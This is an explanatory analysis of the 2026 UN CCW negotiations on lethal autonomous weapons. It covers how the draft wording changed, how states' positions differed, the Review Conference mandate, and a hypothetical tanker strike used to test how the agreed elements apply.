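States have agreed on a detailed text about autonomous weapons, but it does not bind any of them. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a "set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker, such as a political declaration. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries, the whole membership of the CCW, had agreed.

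The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had built up the elements over three years in a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The draft of 18 December 2025 is a useful baseline because delegations later changed much of it, some in the last week. Austria complained afterwards that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

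### Must, should and shall

Treaties usually impose duties with the word "shall". In the elements, "must" mostly marks duties that states already have, while "should" introduces recommendations.

In den Bosch deleted one clause because the group could not agree on "shall" or "should". Under the December text, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. On 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

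The table starts from the December draft by the GGE on LAWS. The last column uses statements by the chair, the ICRC and delegations about later versions.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Verb in December | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | "Is prohibited" | The adopted text still contains prohibitions |
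| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "Is needed" | Became "control and human judgment", which the chair calls a requirement |
| Scale of the operation | Limits on target types, area, duration and number of strikes | Should | The number of strikes was missing from the text debated in the last week |
| Permitted targets | Only military objects, within a defined perimeter | Should | The restriction to objects that are military by nature had gone by July |
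| Changes during a mission | The system cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters | Should | Kept, with "material" changes as the test |
| Command | A responsible human chain of command | Should as a means of control, must for individual accountability | Still in the draft of 3 September |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | Before and during a weapon's use | Should | Must, on Türkiye's account |
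| Traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | None | Added in July, final wording apparently weaker |
| Investigation | Internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations and act on them | Must | Apparently shortened |
| Responsibility | People stay responsible, and nobody can transfer this to machines | "Cannot" | The adopted text still covers responsibility and accountability |

The July draft required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations apparently objected that these terms were not agreed in IHL, and In den Bosch added an explanation of what they meant. But when he presented the adopted text the following week, he mentioned only a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. If this replaced the four terms, the requirement is weaker, because an army can understand in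 general how a munition behaves without being able to reconstruct why it hit a particular truck.

In den Bosch also shortened one of the last paragraphs to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' "internal matters". Judging by its position in the draft, this was probably the paragraph on the duty to investigate. The December version had already left investigations to each state.

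Hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood "must" to reflect existing obligations, which apply to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so the treaty's duty to review new weapons does not apply to it. It also declined to treat the elements as settled customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. On this reading, the stronger verb for legal reviews may require nothing new of Türkiye.

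A post for the Lieber Institute concluded that the final report does little more than restate existing IHL. That seems right for the clauses that use "must". Some recommendations, such as December's advice to take measures against automation bias, go further, but a state that ignored them would break no rule. They may still be useful to officers writing a manual, and critics can ask a government why it doesn't follow advice it helped to draft.

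### Which noun does "human" describe?

The small change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" lets a state say that software settings or a fixed search area provide the control. In the old phrase "human" could describe both nouns, but in the new one it describes only judgement.

Israel welcomed the change for roughly this reason, according to another United Nations transcript from the final week. It thought the old phrase could lead people to expect continuous human control over a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The United Kingdom likewise argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that IHL may require. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the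 control.

In 2025, the United States had questioned the earlier phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it said that the term was new and not a requirement of IHL. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules and the measures that help people follow them.

The ICRC told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but even the ICRC doesn't ask for constant control over the weapon itself. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond. Türkiye went further than either, saying that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

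States disagree more seriously about whether the measures of control are optional. The ICRC considers all of them necessary, although the details will vary, and points out that none sets a maximum area or duration. Canada said that the measures were not existing obligations and that states did not have to follow the full list. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. On Canada's reading, the army in the tanker case could cite its three-hour limit and ignore a less convenient measure.

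### American and Russian policy

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Congressional Research Service explains that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive sets no single level of judgement for every weapon, but it requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

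The commander in the careful version of the tanker case could make a good argument that they met this standard. The directive does not require anyone to look at the tanker, and the commander had decided what to attack, where and for how long, and knew roughly how often the classifier made mistakes.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts the term "human control" more readily than the United States does, but the United States has committed itself to a more definite procedure. Neither policy gives people outside the government a way to challenge the government's decision that the control was sufficient.

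### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, a binding addition to the convention. Support for negotiations was growing. In August, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, there were 76, including 70 parties, or about 55% of the CCW's membership.

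Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so majority support was not enough. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), cited a *Guardian* report that Russia had obstructed tighter limits by drawing out the talks.

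The conference instead gave the GGE two years to produce an instrument and recommend what its legal nature should be. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

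The conference did not rule out a treaty, as Nakamitsu says, but the governments that stopped negotiations this time can also block a binding protocol in 2028. Two more years of drafting will therefore help only if some of them change their minds. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025) reports that Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution. The ICRC says 163 states used it to call for negotiating an instrument. The full Assembly normally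 votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

Some of the 163 states may not support a treaty, since an instrument need not be binding. The figure is also hard to compare with the 100 or so states in Geneva, because every UN member can vote in the First Committee but only 128 states belong to the CCW.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines. The mine ban shows that a majority of states can make law without the largest military powers, but such a treaty does not bind those that stay out, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

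### What would the ICRC add?

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but proposed two additions in its August working paper. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of violations, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

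Stop Killer Robots would likewise prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the rest, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Most treaty proposals have this two-part structure. Switzerland thought the draft elements of 3 September preserved it, and the United States said the draft seemed to handle that point well. The main remaining US concern was whether the text stated the law accurately.

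### The tanker under the agreed elements

The search that killed the three people in the tanker had most of the limits in the elements. The commander had set a type of target, an area and a duration, and had limited the search to ten strikes by launching ten munitions. These limits did not prevent the deaths, and the elements do not specify how strict any of them must be.

Allowing fewer strikes would also have reduced the danger. Suppose the commander believed that there were two launchers in the area and allowed only two strikes, for example by sending two munitions that together could search the whole area. If correct and false matches turned up in random order, the expected number of civilian trucks hit would fall from 1 to about 0.57, and the expected number of launchers hit from 1.8 to about 1.35. The stricter match threshold worked better, since it halved the mistakes and reduced the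 expected number of launchers hit by only 0.2. But a commander who cannot change the threshold can still launch fewer munitions, so the ICRC has a good reason to want the number of strikes back in the text.

In the original search, the staff would also have needed to follow December's recommendation that a person assess the legal obligations, especially those concerning the weapon's effects. A proper assessment would have compared the legal reviewer's limit with the traffic on the road. But the staff failed to make that comparison even though existing law already required them to take precautions, so it is hard to see why a recommendation would have led them to make it.

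Better testing might have saved the driver in both versions of the case. The tester had measured the error rate on a range in good light. If low evening light caused the false match, trials at dusk could have revealed the problem, and the army could have restricted the munitions to daylight. December's draft recommended realistic simulations of operational conditions, but here too it used "should" and so did not require them.

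The ICRC's additions would not have protected the driver, because the munition was targeting a vehicle rather than a person, and a rocket launcher is military by nature. The additions would do more to prevent attacks on surrendering soldiers, or on a bus that has stopped carrying troops.

At the inquiry, the commander could not answer that the munition had chosen the target, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The commander could therefore still be questioned, even in the version where the search was careful. December's duty to investigate would clearly cover the original search, where the staff may have broken the law. The duty applied only to incidents that may involve violations, so an army might decide that it did not cover the careful search, although the army would have to look into the strike to be sure. Either way, the investigation would be internal, and the army would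 not have to tell the driver's family what it found.

A binding and strict duty of traceability would have changed more. If armies had to reconstruct why a weapon hit a particular object, they could not buy munitions that destroy the only image of the target. The procurement officer would have had to choose the model with the image link, and the investigators would have had a picture of the tanker. A crew member watching the screen might even have seen the tanker in time to stop the dive, if the army had assigned someone to watch and the enemy had not jammed the link. An army that expected jamming could not guarantee a record of every strike, so it would have to give up some attacks or ask for an exception.
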